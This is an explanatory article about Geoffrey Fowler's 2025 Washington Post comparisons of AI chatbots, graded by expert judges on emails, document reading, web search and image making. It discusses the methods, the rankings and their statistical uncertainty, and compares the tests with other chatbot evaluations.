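# Geoffrey A. Fowler's 2025 tests of AI chatbots with expert judges

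## The series and how its tests were built

In 2025 Geoffrey A. Fowler, then the technology columnist of The Washington Post, began a series of comparisons of AI chatbots. He gave several chatbots the same everyday task and asked people with professional knowledge of it to grade the results. The tasks included writing emails, reading documents, searching the web, and making or editing pictures. Most of the tools came from large American companies: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, and Meta AI. Some tests added others, such as the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek or Adobe's image generator Firefly.

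Fowler had written the column since October 2017, after 16 years at The Wall Street Journal, according to Roush's *Washington Post tech columnist Fowler among the layoffs* (2026). In *The truth about covering tech at Bezos's Washington Post*, Fowler describes his job as helping consumers and criticising the products and conduct of technology companies, which he did by experimenting with the technology himself. His colleague Chris Velazco supplied the motto "We the users." Fowler took the same approach in other columns, breaking into his own iPhone to see what personal data it sent out while he slept and tracking Amazon's prices around its Prime Day sale. The chatbot tests kept the consumer's point of view but left much of the judging to outsiders. The Post laid Fowler off on 4 February 2026, along with most of its technology reporters and more than 300 other journalists, and he moved to a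 newsletter on the publishing platform Substack.

### The tests and their dates

The series consists of four tests and a summary column. The dates of the first three pieces are fairly firm, but those of the last two are approximate.

- Emails, spring 2025. Five chatbots wrote five kinds of difficult work and personal emails for a panel of communication experts. LeadingAge Ohio's *A Harvard Professor Tested Five AI Assistants* (2025), which reprints the opening of one judge's account in the business magazine Inc., bears the date 24 April, so the grading was over by then.
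- Documents, around the start of June 2025. Five chatbots worked on texts from literature, law, health science and politics. Criminal Law Library Blog's *Which AI Really Gets It?* dates the Post article to 4 June, while the link to it in Erickson, in *Which AI Bot Reads Best?*, contains the date 30 May. An update or a later print edition could account for the gap.
- Search, late August 2025. Librarians from public and university libraries graded the answers of nine AI search tools, meaning chatbots or search features that look up web pages and write an answer from them. Asia Business Daily's *The Most Accurate Free AI Revealed... ChatGPT Ranks Second, Who Is No.1?* relayed the results from a news agency report of 27 August.
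- Images, some time between 20 November 2025 and early February 2026. The Saudi newspaper Okaz lists among the five tools Gemini 3 Pro with Nano Banana Pro, Google's image model, and Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) gives 20 November as that model's release date.
- The summarising column, "ChatGPT is overrated. Here's what to use instead", exact date unknown. A discussion on a forum for Mac users, *The AI Fight Club (Washington Post)*, quotes it at length. Fowler cites the image test in it, so it came later than that test, and he wrote it for the Post, which puts it before the layoff in all likelihood.

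### From task to ranking

For each test, Fowler first chose a task that people really give to chatbots. *The AI Fight Club (Washington Post)* reproduces passages in which he counts dozens of challenges, including breakup texts, legal contracts, hard research questions and photo edits. He started with emails because drafting them was, as he told the judges, "one of the first truly useful things AI can do in your life", and he expected the skill to carry over to other writing. The search test had the narrower aim of finding tools that save time without giving wrong answers, according to an extract posted by the trade association OAIMA.

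Fowler then gave every tool the same task. According to Office Watch's *AI Image Maker & Editor Tests, Full Comparison of Leading Tools*, each system in the image tests received an identical prompt and, for edits, the same picture. This meant no tool got an easier question, but chance could still affect the results, because a chatbot picks its words partly at random and the same prompt can produce a good letter on one attempt and a dull one on the next. It is unclear from the reports on the tests how many times Fowler ran each prompt, or whether he kept the first answer or chose among several.

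The judges scored the answers. The email panel evaluated 150 emails in total, according to panel member Gallo (2025) in *I Tested 5 AI Assistants*, the opening of which LeadingAge Ohio reprinted. Fowler had slipped his own emails in among those from the five chatbots. The total may count readings rather than separate emails. If each of the six writers produced one email of each of five kinds, there would be 30 emails, and five judges reading them all would make 150 readings. This is a guess from the arithmetic, and 150 separate emails would also fit the total.

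Finally, Fowler combined the grades into an overall score for each tool and ranked the tools by score. It is unclear how he weighted the parts, and the weights matter when a tool is good at one thing and poor at another, as Erickson reports of the document test. For example, a hypothetical tool that earns 8 out of 10 on a contract and 4 on a novel would beat one that earns 5 and 6, by an average of 6 to 5.5. If the test included a second novel and each tool earned the same grade on it as on the first, the second tool would win, 5.7 to 5.3. A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the scores are. Office Watch's *Copilot loses an AI writing competition* objected to the phrase "clear winner" in the Post's headline on the email test, because Claude's lead over three of its rivals was modest and the real outlier was Copilot, in last place.

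### What expert judges can see

Some chatbot tests need no experts. FlowingData's *Testing citation skills and overconfidence of AI chatbots* (2025) summarises one from March 2025, in which Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar, for Columbia Journalism Review, asked several chatbots to identify news articles. The chatbots got more than 60 percent of the queries wrong. Each article had one publisher and one headline, so anyone with the list could mark the answers. Marking with this kind of answer key takes little work, and two people will reach nearly the same total.

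An apology has no answer key. It can include every required fact and still offend the recipient, and Fowler's email judges mostly talked about tone. Gallo records that Erica Dhawan, a member of the panel, praised Claude for language that was respectful "without being overly corporate or impersonal". The judges disliked that Copilot tended to open with some version of "hope you're well". A program could count that phrase, but only after somebody had decided that it was a fault.

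Specialists also notice omissions. Every sentence in a contract summary may be true, yet the summary may leave out the clause that will cost the tenant money. To spot the gap, a judge has to know what belongs in the summary. Fowler's judge for the rental agreement was Sterling Miller, a longtime corporate lawyer. The column on summarising also mentions best-selling authors and a renowned scientist among the judges, who presumably graded the literary and medical texts.

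Librarians are trained to evaluate sources, which matters because an AI search tool can accurately report a web page that is itself out of date. Several tools did roughly this on one of Fowler's questions, about treatments for the breast infection mastitis. Criminal Law Library Blog argues more generally that librarians should audit chatbots for factual accuracy because they are trained in research methods and in evaluating information.

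A larger, later study suggests how much a test can miss if it checks only for factual errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots. On elections, 90 percent of the answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36 percent contained a factual error, so more than half failed for some other reason.

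According to Okaz, three experts judged the image test: David Carson, a Pulitzer Prize-winning photojournalist; a digital artist whose name the newspaper spells Dalia Dreiser; and Pratik Naik, a photo-editing specialist. The tasks included changing celebrities' faces, producing precise expressions of emotion, and drawing hands with the fingers clasped behind a head, which has long been difficult for image models. One task was to remove the actor Robert Pattinson from a photograph with Kristen Stewart. Carson said "wow" at Gemini's version, which included details such as light reflecting from the sequins of a dress, and he could not tell that AI had made it.

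Gemini came first and Firefly last. Okaz attributes Firefly's result to the narrower stock of pictures that Adobe trained it on, which is plausible, but Fowler's test could not establish it. Gemini also made the error that most annoyed the panel. When asked for a picture of an Oscar-winning actor, it produced a good likeness but added a forged signature that credited the image to a real photographer. A check for sharpness, correct anatomy or agreement with the prompt would probably have missed this, but the judges, whose livelihoods depend on being credited for their work, noticed it.

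### What the judges bring with them

The same three judges praised Gemini for technical quality and called ChatGPT's pictures the most inventive, despite mistakes in hands and faces. Which chatbot deserved to win depends on what a picture is for, since a newspaper photographer has reason to put accuracy first and an artist may not. Taste also affects the email test. Some readers find a warm, chatty apology sincere and others find it presumptuous, and judges who teach communication for a living may lean one way more than the people who receive ordinary emails.

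Such preferences count for more on a small panel. The image test and the search test each had three judges, as Fowler says in the extract from OAIMA. If two judges give a tool 8 out of 10 and the third gives it 5, the average drops from 8 to 7, which can be enough to lose a place in a close field. With thirty judges, a single 5 among 8s would lower the average by only 0.1. A research benchmark for the aesthetic quality of images, announced by UC Santa Barbara and its partners, uses more than 13,000 expert judgments, which a newspaper column could not afford.

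It may be fairer to compare Fowler's tests with what reporters otherwise do. Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* describes newsrooms without precise standards for AI tools, where many reporters rely on what the data reporter Cynthia Tu calls "vibe checks", playing with a tool until they have a feeling about it. Fowler's tests are considerably better because they compare several tools on fixed tasks and use graders who know the subject. They are still far from precise enough to separate two tools a few points apart.

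### Blind judging

Judges who know that an answer comes from ChatGPT can let their opinion of ChatGPT affect the grade without noticing. The usual remedy is blind judging, in which the graders do not know which tool produced which answer. AI Blew My Mind's *We Blind-Tested ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini* (2026) describes a reader poll in which the organisers removed the labels from the answers and shuffled their order before asking 134 people to vote. Newspapers had used blind tests on chatbots before Fowler did. MishTalk's *Chatbot Wars* quotes one of them, a Wall Street Journal comparison of five chatbots on everyday skills.

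Of Fowler's four tests, only the email test has a documented blind procedure. Gallo recalls that the judges read all the emails without knowing which chatbot had written them. This also let Fowler test whether they could tell his own emails from the chatbots'. It is unclear from the available reports whether the judges saw the tools' names in the document, search and image tests. Carson did not recognise Gemini's edit as AI work, but that reflects how the picture looked and does not show what the panel knew about its origin.

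Removing names does not always hide which chatbot wrote an answer. Someone who uses Copilot every day might recognise its stock greeting, and the way an AI search tool lays out links can identify it unless the organiser copies every answer into one plain format. Even imperfect blinding helps, because a judge who suspects a brand is less certain of it than one who reads its name.

### A version on a date

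Companies replace a chatbot's model, the trained AI system that produces its answers, while keeping the chatbot's name. Smith (2025), in *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?*, puts the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the Thursday before 12 August 2025, between Fowler's document test and his search test. The ChatGPT that read contracts around the start of June therefore ran on a different model from the "ChatGPT 5" that answered the librarians' questions in August, and comparing their places in the two rankings does not show whether ChatGPT improved or declined.

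One company's technology can also appear under several names and perform differently under each. Copilot draws on OpenAI's models, yet it finished behind ChatGPT in the email test. Office Watch suspects the cause is Microsoft's adjustments for corporate customers, which would explain Copilot's stiff tone. Fowler's judges graded the whole product as users found it that week, including the maker's hidden instructions and settings.

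Image tools changed fastest. Google released the first Nano Banana in August 2025 and Nano Banana Pro in November, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had responded with a new image model by 16 December. Okaz identifies OpenAI's entry in the image test only as "ChatGPT-5", so the judges may have seen pictures from either the old model or the new one. Office Watch called the results a "snapshot in time" and told readers to expect different scores within six months, or even three.

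That caution was sensible. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, an article on a later Google model, cites a public leaderboard for image editing on which OpenAI's December model scored 1,268 and Nano Banana Pro, the winner of Fowler's test, scored 1,250. These are Elo ratings, which rise when people prefer a model's picture to a rival's. On the usual Elo scale, an 18-point lead means winning about 53 of every 100 comparisons.

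## The email and document tests

### Five difficult emails

Fowler's email test used messages that most people would rather put off. AiToolGo's *AI Email Writing Showdown*, an apparently machine-made summary of his column, lists five: an apology for an insensitive remark, a chief executive's announcement of layoffs, a humorous request to a spouse, an odd proposal at work, and a breakup message. It names the judges as Erica Dhawan, Ann Handley, Shari Harley, Pamela Skillings and Carmine Gallo, and its link to the column contains the date 26 March 2025. Machine-made summaries can contain errors, but this one agrees with Gallo and Office Watch wherever they cover the same details.

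The judges read the emails blind and scored them for clarity, tone, authenticity and overall effectiveness. AiToolGo lists five tasks and five judges, which makes it more likely that the total of 150 emails counts each judge's reading of an email separately, though no source confirms this. Fowler remarked that Copilot opened with some form of "hope you're well" on three of the five tests, which suggests that each tool wrote one email per task. In that case, each tool's score depends on only five emails.

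Claude came first with 50 points out of 100, and Copilot came last with 23. DeepSeek, Gemini and ChatGPT finished between them in that order, with scores of 40 to 45 according to Office Watch. AiToolGo gives Gemini 44, so DeepSeek would have scored 44 or 45 and ChatGPT between 40 and 44.

The judges found Copilot stiff and long-winded. It often used twice as many words as the other chatbots, and its breakup message ended with a hope to "keep things amicable", which struck them as unnatural. Gemini did better with the breakup, writing a simple message that the judges thought would do the least damage, though they felt a friend would have written something more heartfelt.

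Claude's layoff announcement admitted that the severance package was modest. Its humorous email proposing a move to the North Pole imagined the reader searching for "how to divorce someone who wants to live with polar bears". In both cases Claude anticipated the reader's objection and addressed it. Laid-off employees will notice a small payment whether or not the letter mentions it, and an employer who admits it at least seems to have thought about them. Copilot's greeting would fit a letter to anyone. *The AI Fight Club (Washington Post)* quotes Skillings as saying that Claude's apology "communicates real human emotion and thoughtful consideration".

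### How clear a win

Office Watch also objected to the phrase "clear winner" because Claude scored only 50 percent. But the phrase compares Claude with the other tools, and Claude could have beaten them easily while still writing poor emails. A better reason to doubt the phrase is that Claude finished only five or six points ahead of DeepSeek.

If the five emails counted equally, a drop of 25 to 30 points on one email would have erased that lead. Judges could easily differ by that much over a joke about polar bears. Copilot's last place is more certain, because it trailed ChatGPT by at least 17 points and would have needed about 85 more points on one email to catch up.

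Claude's grade of 50 out of 100 would be a fail in most schools, but according to AiToolGo, its emails outscored Fowler's own, the only ones in the test written by a human. If a journalist with more than two decades of experience also scored below 50, the judges were probably marking severely. But Fowler is only one writer, and a technology columnist may have had little practice at announcing layoffs.

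### Gallo's doubts

Gallo later learned that his own scores favoured the human-written emails. Claude still finished ahead of Fowler, possibly because other judges preferred it, and Fowler said that the five judges did not always agree. They did agree that a polite email could still seem insincere. Gallo credits chatbots with good outlines, flow and clarity of argument, but finds their prose stilted and short on emotion.

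The judges may have been harder on insincerity than ordinary recipients would be, because they knew they were taking part in a test of AI writing, though not which chatbot had written which email. An article from the University of Michigan describes two experiments in which Jiaqi Zhu and a colleague showed AI-written messages, such as an emailed apology, to more than 1,300 people in the United States. Most people did not consider that AI might have written a personal message, but those who knew AI had written it thought less of the sender. Fowler's judges had reason to look for signs of AI in every line, so their scores may overstate how much a chatbot's email hurts the recipient's opinion of the sender, unless the recipient finds out that AI wrote it.

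Gallo also warns that people who rely on AI for emails, résumés and memos will begin to sound alike, and says corporate recruiters are already noticing it. His example is Apple's 1997 slogan, "Think Different". Claude told him that it would almost certainly have written "Think Differently", because its training emphasises correct grammar. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot's account of what it would have done is only more generated text. Gallo could have learned more by asking for slogans many times and counting the ungrammatical ones.

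Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) offer better support for the warning in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*. They collected more than 600 emails by people and AI models and had another model rate them for empathy and formality. Most of the AI emails were both formal and empathetic, while the human ones varied much more. When models rewrote the human emails, the new versions moved toward the AI style, and the emails furthest from it changed the most.

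The researchers also asked one model, Qwen 3, to turn AI-written emails into ones that were neither formal nor empathetic. It failed until it had human examples to imitate. Even with the examples, it was much worse at predicting blunt human emails than blunt AI ones. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word or part of a word, was 10.8 for the human emails and 2.4 for the AI ones. Nguyen and colleagues point out that bluntness can be useful, for instance to a customer whose complaint is stuck in a company's bureaucracy.

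### When an AI model does the judging

Another result from the same study seems to go against Gallo's preference. Nguyen and colleagues built a game in which the player, a human resources officer at a fictional company, must handle five awkward situations by email. In one, the officer must refuse a new employee a private office without dampening his enthusiasm for the job. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the recipient and decided whether each email had achieved its goal.

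Human players passed on 23.5 percent of their attempts. The best models, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, passed on 48 and 54 percent. Three middling models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, passed on 22 to 28 percent, about the same as the people. Combining human and model writing sometimes worked better than either alone. In the private office case, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku passed 40 percent of the time with their own emails and nearly always when they rewrote human drafts.

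These pass rates depend on what the judge was looking for. For the private office, the researchers told GPT-4o to check that the message would convince the employee, and that his actual thoughts should matter less. Fowler's panel cared a lot about whether the reader would believe the writer, and an email can easily pass the first test and fail the second. Length may also have mattered, since longer emails can appeal to an AI judge, while Fowler's judges held wordiness against Copilot. The models wrote longer emails than the people did, but GPT-4o still mostly preferred the models' emails after the researchers controlled for length.

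AI judges also disagree with each other. The new employee was to earn $200,000, up from $150,000 in his previous job, and the email could remind him of the increase to discourage him from asking for more. Smaller models rated the reminder favorably, while larger ones marked it down, and the researchers thought it tactless. The researchers measured agreement between pairs of models with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The most capable models reached about 0.5.

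Agreement rose with model size, but models trained on similar text could agree with one another and still differ from human readers. Grading by an AI judge therefore still depends on taste, but on a model's instead of that of five communication experts. Personal emails such as apologies are written for people, which is a good reason to use human judges for them, even though they cost more and can grade far fewer emails.

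The two tests differed in their tasks and writers as well as their judges, so they don't show that human judges prefer human writing and AI judges prefer AI writing. Some of the game's players also turned curt after repeated failures, which Fowler presumably did not. To isolate the effect of the judge, people and models would have to grade the same emails.

In *A genre, scoring and authorship analysis of AI-generated and human-written refusal emails*, human assessors graded emails that turned down business requests. Gemini's scores did not differ significantly from the human writers' scores, but ChatGPT's were lower. Fowler's judges also put Gemini ahead of ChatGPT. The assessors recognised 68.1 percent of the AI-generated emails as AI-generated.

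Companies can measure marketing emails more directly by counting sales, but no comparable measure exists for a breakup message. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports on trials in which customers received emails written by humans, by AI, or by AI with human editing. All three groups brought in far more profit than a control group, with little difference among them.

### Five chatbots as readers

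For the document test, Fowler replaced DeepSeek with Meta AI and tested reading instead of writing. The five chatbots answered questions about medical research, legal contracts, speeches by Donald Trump, and a novel set in the Civil War. Erickson, writing for the organisation Santa Cruz Works, reports that Fowler asked each chatbot 115 questions. That would have given the expert judges 575 answers to assess, a heavy load. The figure may instead be the total for all five chatbots, which would be 23 questions each, but no other independent report gives a number.

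Claude won overall, as Criminal Law Library Blog also reports. It led in two of the four subjects, law and medical research, and was the only tool to earn a perfect 10 for summarising a scientific paper. ChatGPT led in the other two, politics and literature, where the judges liked its thoughtful answers about the speeches and its insight into the novel's emotions. It probably missed first place because it did poorly on the contracts.

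Meta AI, Copilot and Gemini often oversimplified the texts or missed major points. Gemini had particular trouble with the novel, and one expert compared its answer to a clueless book club member's contribution. The test used only one novel, however, and a chatbot that misread it may do better with another.

No tool scored above 70 percent, which Erickson equates with a D+. Claude scored a perfect 10 on one task, so it must have done much worse on others. This unevenness is a problem for users, because someone who hasn't read a document can't easily tell whether the chatbot's answer about it is good. The lawyer Sterling Miller said that Claude's suggested changes to a rental agreement came closest to being a "good substitute for a lawyer". Fowler later chose Claude for his own writing and document work.

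### No inventions found

Erickson also reports that Claude never hallucinated (presented a made-up statement as fact). Fowler says the same in his later column, adding that Claude was the only one of the five chatbots that didn't. But the test covered only one set of answers, so Claude may still hallucinate at other times.

If a chatbot makes something up in one answer out of 50, and each answer is independent, its chance of answering 115 questions without an invention is 0.98^115, or about 10 percent. With 23 questions, the chance is 63 percent. So if Erickson's figure refers to the smaller number, even this chatbot would probably have a clean record. A clean record also depends on the judges noticing any inventions, and a plausible false detail about a long contract is easy to miss.

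A clean record also doesn't rule out omissions, such as a costly clause missing from a contract summary. Researchers measure errors and omissions separately. Precision is the share of an answer's statements that are correct, and recall is the share of the important facts that the answer includes. Princeton CITP's *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* describes a benchmark that combines the two into a score called F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. If a summary makes five statements, all true, that cover five of a paper's 20 important facts, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.25, and its F1 is 0.4. Claude's clean record covers only one kind of precision error, since a chatbot can also misread a sentence that is in the document.

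When Columbia Journalism Review compared AI summaries of local government transcripts with human ones, the AI summaries often left out facts. The long AI summaries included only about half the facts in the human versions. Each took about a minute to produce, compared with three to four hours for a person, so a reporter might still use them to decide which transcripts to read in full.

The independent reports mention no human score on Fowler's documents, so the ceiling of 70 percent is as hard to interpret as Claude's 50 for emails. A busy lawyer might have scored 65 or 90 on the same questions. Salinas et al. (2026) did include human answers, from 16 American law professors who wrote 40 questions for contracts courses, answered them, and judged 2,918 anonymous comparisons between human and AI responses. The AI answers won about 75 percent of the time. The professors flagged 3.5 percent of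 the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12 percent of their colleagues'. Explaining contract law to students is a different task from finding the trap in a particular lease, and the models were a year newer than Fowler's, but the result shows that experts who criticise AI answers may be just as critical of one another's.

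## The librarians' test of AI search tools

In the document test, each chatbot received the text it had to read. An AI search tool must first find the right text on the web, so it can fail in one more way. Fowler tested nine such tools in July and August 2025. The Post published the results on 27 August, according to *We tested which AI gave the best answers without making stuff up* (2025), a short notice from George Mason University, one judge's employer, that repeats the column's headline.

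That judge was Trevor Watkins, a teaching librarian whose research interests include AI, according to NISO, a standards body for libraries and publishers. The other two were Chris Markman of the Palo Alto City Library and Sharesly Rodriguez of San José State University. Jordan News' *5 Tips for Getting Better Answers from Artificial Intelligence* spells Rodriguez's first name "Sharsley" and Fowler's "Jeffrey". The article credits an Arabic newspaper, so the names probably changed in translation.

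### The questions and the tools

The 30 questions fell into five categories: trivia, specialist sources, recent events, built-in bias and images. Asia Business Daily quotes the Post as saying that the test "deliberately targeted the weaknesses of AI", so a tool would probably score higher on everyday questions. Fowler used only free versions, so he tested Grok 3 instead of Grok 4, the newest model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

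The nine tools include ChatGPT twice, once with GPT-5 and once with an older model that Asia Business Daily calls GPT-4 Turbo. That label is probably wrong. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, free users in early summer 2025 got GPT-4o, then the smaller GPT-4.1 mini after they reached their usage limit. OpenAI then launched GPT-5 and retired eight older models from ChatGPT. GPT-4 Turbo isn't on the list of retired models that Willison (2025) quotes in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*.

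The confusion may have come from ChatGPT misidentifying its own model. In *GPT-4x models don't know their own exact model ID*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user recalls that GPT-4o twice identified itself as GPT-4-turbo. A tester who asked the free chatbot for its version could have received the same answer. Another forum post, *When i ask GPT-5 what's your model it says GPT-4o, why?*, shows a GPT-5 model making the same kind of mistake, so a chatbot's answer is weak evidence of which model is running. GPT-4o is the most likely candidate, but no source confirms it.

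The name "GPT-5" is also imprecise, because ChatGPT chose among several models depending on the question. The AI commentator Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), complained that people who didn't pay to pick a model sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst. The librarians may therefore have graded answers from both strong and weak models under the name "GPT-5".

The reported number of grades doesn't match the other figures either. If three judges each graded 30 answers from each of nine tools, they gave 810 grades. Asia Business Daily puts the number at 900, and so does a line that the personal blog mesazona (2025) seems to have copied from the Post. Fowler may have tested a tenth tool and left it out of the ranking, which would bring the total to exactly 900, but none of the reports mentions one. The 900 could also be a rounded figure.

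### The scores

Asia Business Daily gives exact scores for five of the nine tools. The other four must have finished between Perplexity, in third place, and Grok 3, in eighth.

| Place | Tool | Score out of 100 | Categories won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google AI Mode | 60.2 | Trivia, recent events |
| 2 | ChatGPT with GPT-5 | 55.1 | None |
| 3 | Perplexity | 51.3 | Images |
| 4 to 7 | Bing Copilot | 40.1 to 51.3 | Specialist sources |
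| 4 to 7 | ChatGPT with the older model | 40.1 to 51.3 | Built-in bias |
| 4 to 7 | Claude | 40.1 to 51.3 | None |
| 4 to 7 | Google AI Overviews | 40.1 to 51.3 | None |
| 8 | Grok 3 | 40.1 | None |
| 9 | Meta AI | 33.7 | None |

Claude had won the email and document tests but came no higher than fourth here. Neither writing an email nor reading a supplied contract requires a chatbot to find information, and one that reads well but searches poorly can accurately summarize the wrong page. ChatGPT with GPT-5 came second without winning a category, so it must have done fairly well in several of them.

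Okaz gives some reasons for the results. It says Bing Copilot was good at reaching rare documents, Grok and Meta AI drew on unreliable social media material, and ChatGPT had some trouble keeping up with recent sources. Asia Business Daily reports that GPT-5 did better than the older model overall but scored below it in some areas.

### AI Mode and AI Overviews

Two of the nine tools were part of Google's search page. AI Overviews appeared by default above the ordinary results, while users had to click a button to reach AI Mode. According to Jordan News, AI Mode beat every other tool, including AI Overviews.

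A difference in models doesn't obviously explain the gap. Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, announced in May 2025 that both features would use a custom version of Gemini 2.5. But Reid (2025) also says in *AI in Search* that new capabilities come to AI Mode first, so their models may not have been identical by August.

The clearer difference was in how AI Mode searched. It used a technique Google calls query fan-out, in which the system breaks a question into subtopics, runs many searches at once, and writes one answer from the results. Suppose someone asks which candidate for mayor has raised more money since the last debate. A single search for that sentence might return articles about an earlier election. Separate searches for the date of the debate, each candidate's latest filing and this week's campaign news are more likely to find the current figures.

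This matters most for events too recent to be in a model's training data. Without live search, GPT-5 had no information from after 30 September 2024, Jordan News reports, so it needed to find the right page to answer a question about the summer of 2025. If one search has a 40 percent chance of finding that page, five independent searches have a 1 − 0.6^5 chance, or about 92 percent. Real searches overlap, so the gain would be smaller. More searches also return more outdated pages, and the model still has to identify the current one. Several tools failed to do this on the question about mastitis.

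Fowler's test compared whole products, so it could not isolate the effect of fan-out. AI Overviews also used the technique for some questions, according to Search Engine Journal's *Query Fan-Out Technique in AI Mode*. Fan-out is still the best available explanation for AI Mode's win on questions about recent events.

Rediff's *AI Search Reshapes Google's Future* (2026) describes a new Google search page that combines AI Mode and AI Overviews in one interface. By then AI Mode had more than one billion monthly users, according to a Google figure in Branding in Asia's *Google Search Is No Longer Just a Search Engine*. The advice to choose AI Mode over AI Overviews was useful in August 2025 but applies less well to the new page.

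### How much a lead of 5.1 points means

AI Mode beat ChatGPT with GPT-5 by 5.1 points. If all 30 questions counted equally, that lead equals about one and a half questions answered perfectly instead of completely wrong. Replacing two of the questions could have reversed their ranking.

Estimating the role of chance requires knowing how much a tool's marks varied from question to question, which the reports don't give. The following calculation assumes a standard deviation of 35 points, which is plausible if a tool did very well on some questions and very badly on others. The standard error is roughly how far an average over 30 questions typically falls from the average over a huge pool of similar ones. Here it would be 35/√30, or about 6.4 points. If two tools had answered different sets of questions, the standard error of the gap between their averages would be 6.4 × √2, or about 9 points,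 which is well above 5.1.

The tools answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. Questions that are hard for one tool tend to be hard for another, and subtracting one tool's marks from the other's cancels this shared difficulty. If r is the correlation between two tools' marks, the standard error of the gap falls to about 9 × √(1 − r). That is 6.4 points with a correlation of 0.5, and 4 points with 0.8. The usual rule of thumb is that a gap should be about twice its standard error to be treated as more than luck. A lead of 5.1 points would meet that threshold only if the correlation were above about 0.92, which is unlikely for tools with such different strengths.

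So the test gives only weak evidence that AI Mode was better than ChatGPT. Willison, a programmer who tried both soon afterwards, found AI Mode "very similar to GPT-5 search" but much faster. The evidence that AI Mode was better than Meta AI is stronger, because the gap of 26.5 points is almost three times even the larger standard error of 9.

The category winners are less certain than the overall ranking. If Fowler divided the questions evenly, each category had six, and a tool's average in a category would have a standard error of about 14 points. Perplexity's win on images could have depended on a single picture. More judges wouldn't have helped, because they would have graded the same questions.

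### Two other tests from 2025

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a much larger test in March 2025, in which chatbots misidentified news articles more than 60 percent of the time. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes how the researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, copied a passage from each article, and asked eight tools for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They chose only passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results.

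Perplexity gave wrong answers to 37 percent of the queries and Grok 3 to 94 percent. Each tool was given 200 queries, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. Fowler's judges also put Perplexity well ahead of Grok 3, which makes that part of his ranking more believable. But the agreement is limited evidence, because many of the publishers had blocked some of the tools from reading their sites, and finding the source of a quotation is a narrower task than answering a question.

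The Tow Center also recorded whether the tools expressed doubt or declined to answer. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses, and it never declined to answer. Copilot declined more often than it answered. A tool that guesses will tend to score better than one that declines if declining earns no credit, but it may score worse if errors lose points. It is unclear from the reports on Fowler's test how it handled this, even though his headline referred to answers "without making stuff up".

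The paid versions, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, identified more articles than the free versions but also made more errors, mostly because they less often declined to answer. A test of paid tools might therefore have produced higher scores than Fowler's without producing fewer false answers.

A study of university library questions resembles Fowler's test more closely. Whitfield and Yang gave four chatbots 28 questions that people had sent to the Rider University library between July 2023 and May 2024. They rated every answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, friendliness and instructiveness. Shen reports in *Popular GenAI Chatbots Vary in Capabilities to Answer Academic Reference Questions* that Gemini scored 592 out of 1,120 points, ChatGPT 4.0 542, ChatGPT 3.5 502, and Copilot 433.

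Gemini's lead over ChatGPT 4.0 equals about 4.5 points out of 100, close to AI Mode's lead in Fowler's test. The researchers found statistically significant differences among the four chatbots in relevance and friendliness but not in accuracy, where chance could easily have produced the differences they saw. The chatbots may still have differed in accuracy, because 28 questions are too few to reveal a modest difference. With the assumed spread of 35 points and a correlation of 0.5, it would take about 190 questions to establish a lead of 5.1 points.

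### Search in 2026

The best tools now find recent facts far more reliably. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six models with web search on 2,100 questions over 14 days in February. They drew the questions from same-day BBC News articles in six languages and gave each question five answer choices. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 percent correctly, Grok 4 95.0 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7 percent, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4 percent and GPT-5 85.0 percent. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, reached 69.0 percent.

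The 95.6 score isn't comparable with AI Mode's 60.2, so the two don't show that search improved by 35 points in six months. Fowler picked questions that would expose weaknesses, whereas the questions behind the 95.6 asked for details from well-indexed news articles and listed the correct answer among the options. In a one-day check without options, average accuracy dropped from 86.9 percent to about 70 percent. Blind guessing explains only part of this drop, because a tool that knows 70 percent of the answers and guesses the rest from five options should score 76 percent. The options probably helped the models in other ways too, such as by showing them what to look for.

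A tool's score also depends on how half-right answers are counted, and the reports on the librarians' test don't give Fowler's rule for them. A tool that got 15 of 30 questions right, six half right and nine wrong would score 60 if half-right answers earned half a point and 50 if they earned nothing. The failure rate in Forum AI's election study, which Bloomberg Government reported, depended even more on what counted as a failure.

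Comparing rankings within each test is a little safer. Grok 3 came eighth of nine in Fowler's test, and Grok 4 came second of six in February. Some of that rise may be due to its access to the BBC's site. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers, while Claude and GPT-5 almost never did, possibly because their makers respect the BBC's restrictions on automated reading. Gemini 3 Flash also had an advantage, because the researchers used it to write the questions.

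The study also helps explain why AI Mode's many searches were useful. The researchers sorted 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8 percent, the model failed to find relevant material, and in another 32.7 percent it answered from a related source with different details. Misreading the correct source caused only 3.3 percent. One Hindi question, for example, was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The figure in the BBC article was 7 percent, but a model found an English-language page with a figure of 10 to 12 percent and answered 10. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other five languages.

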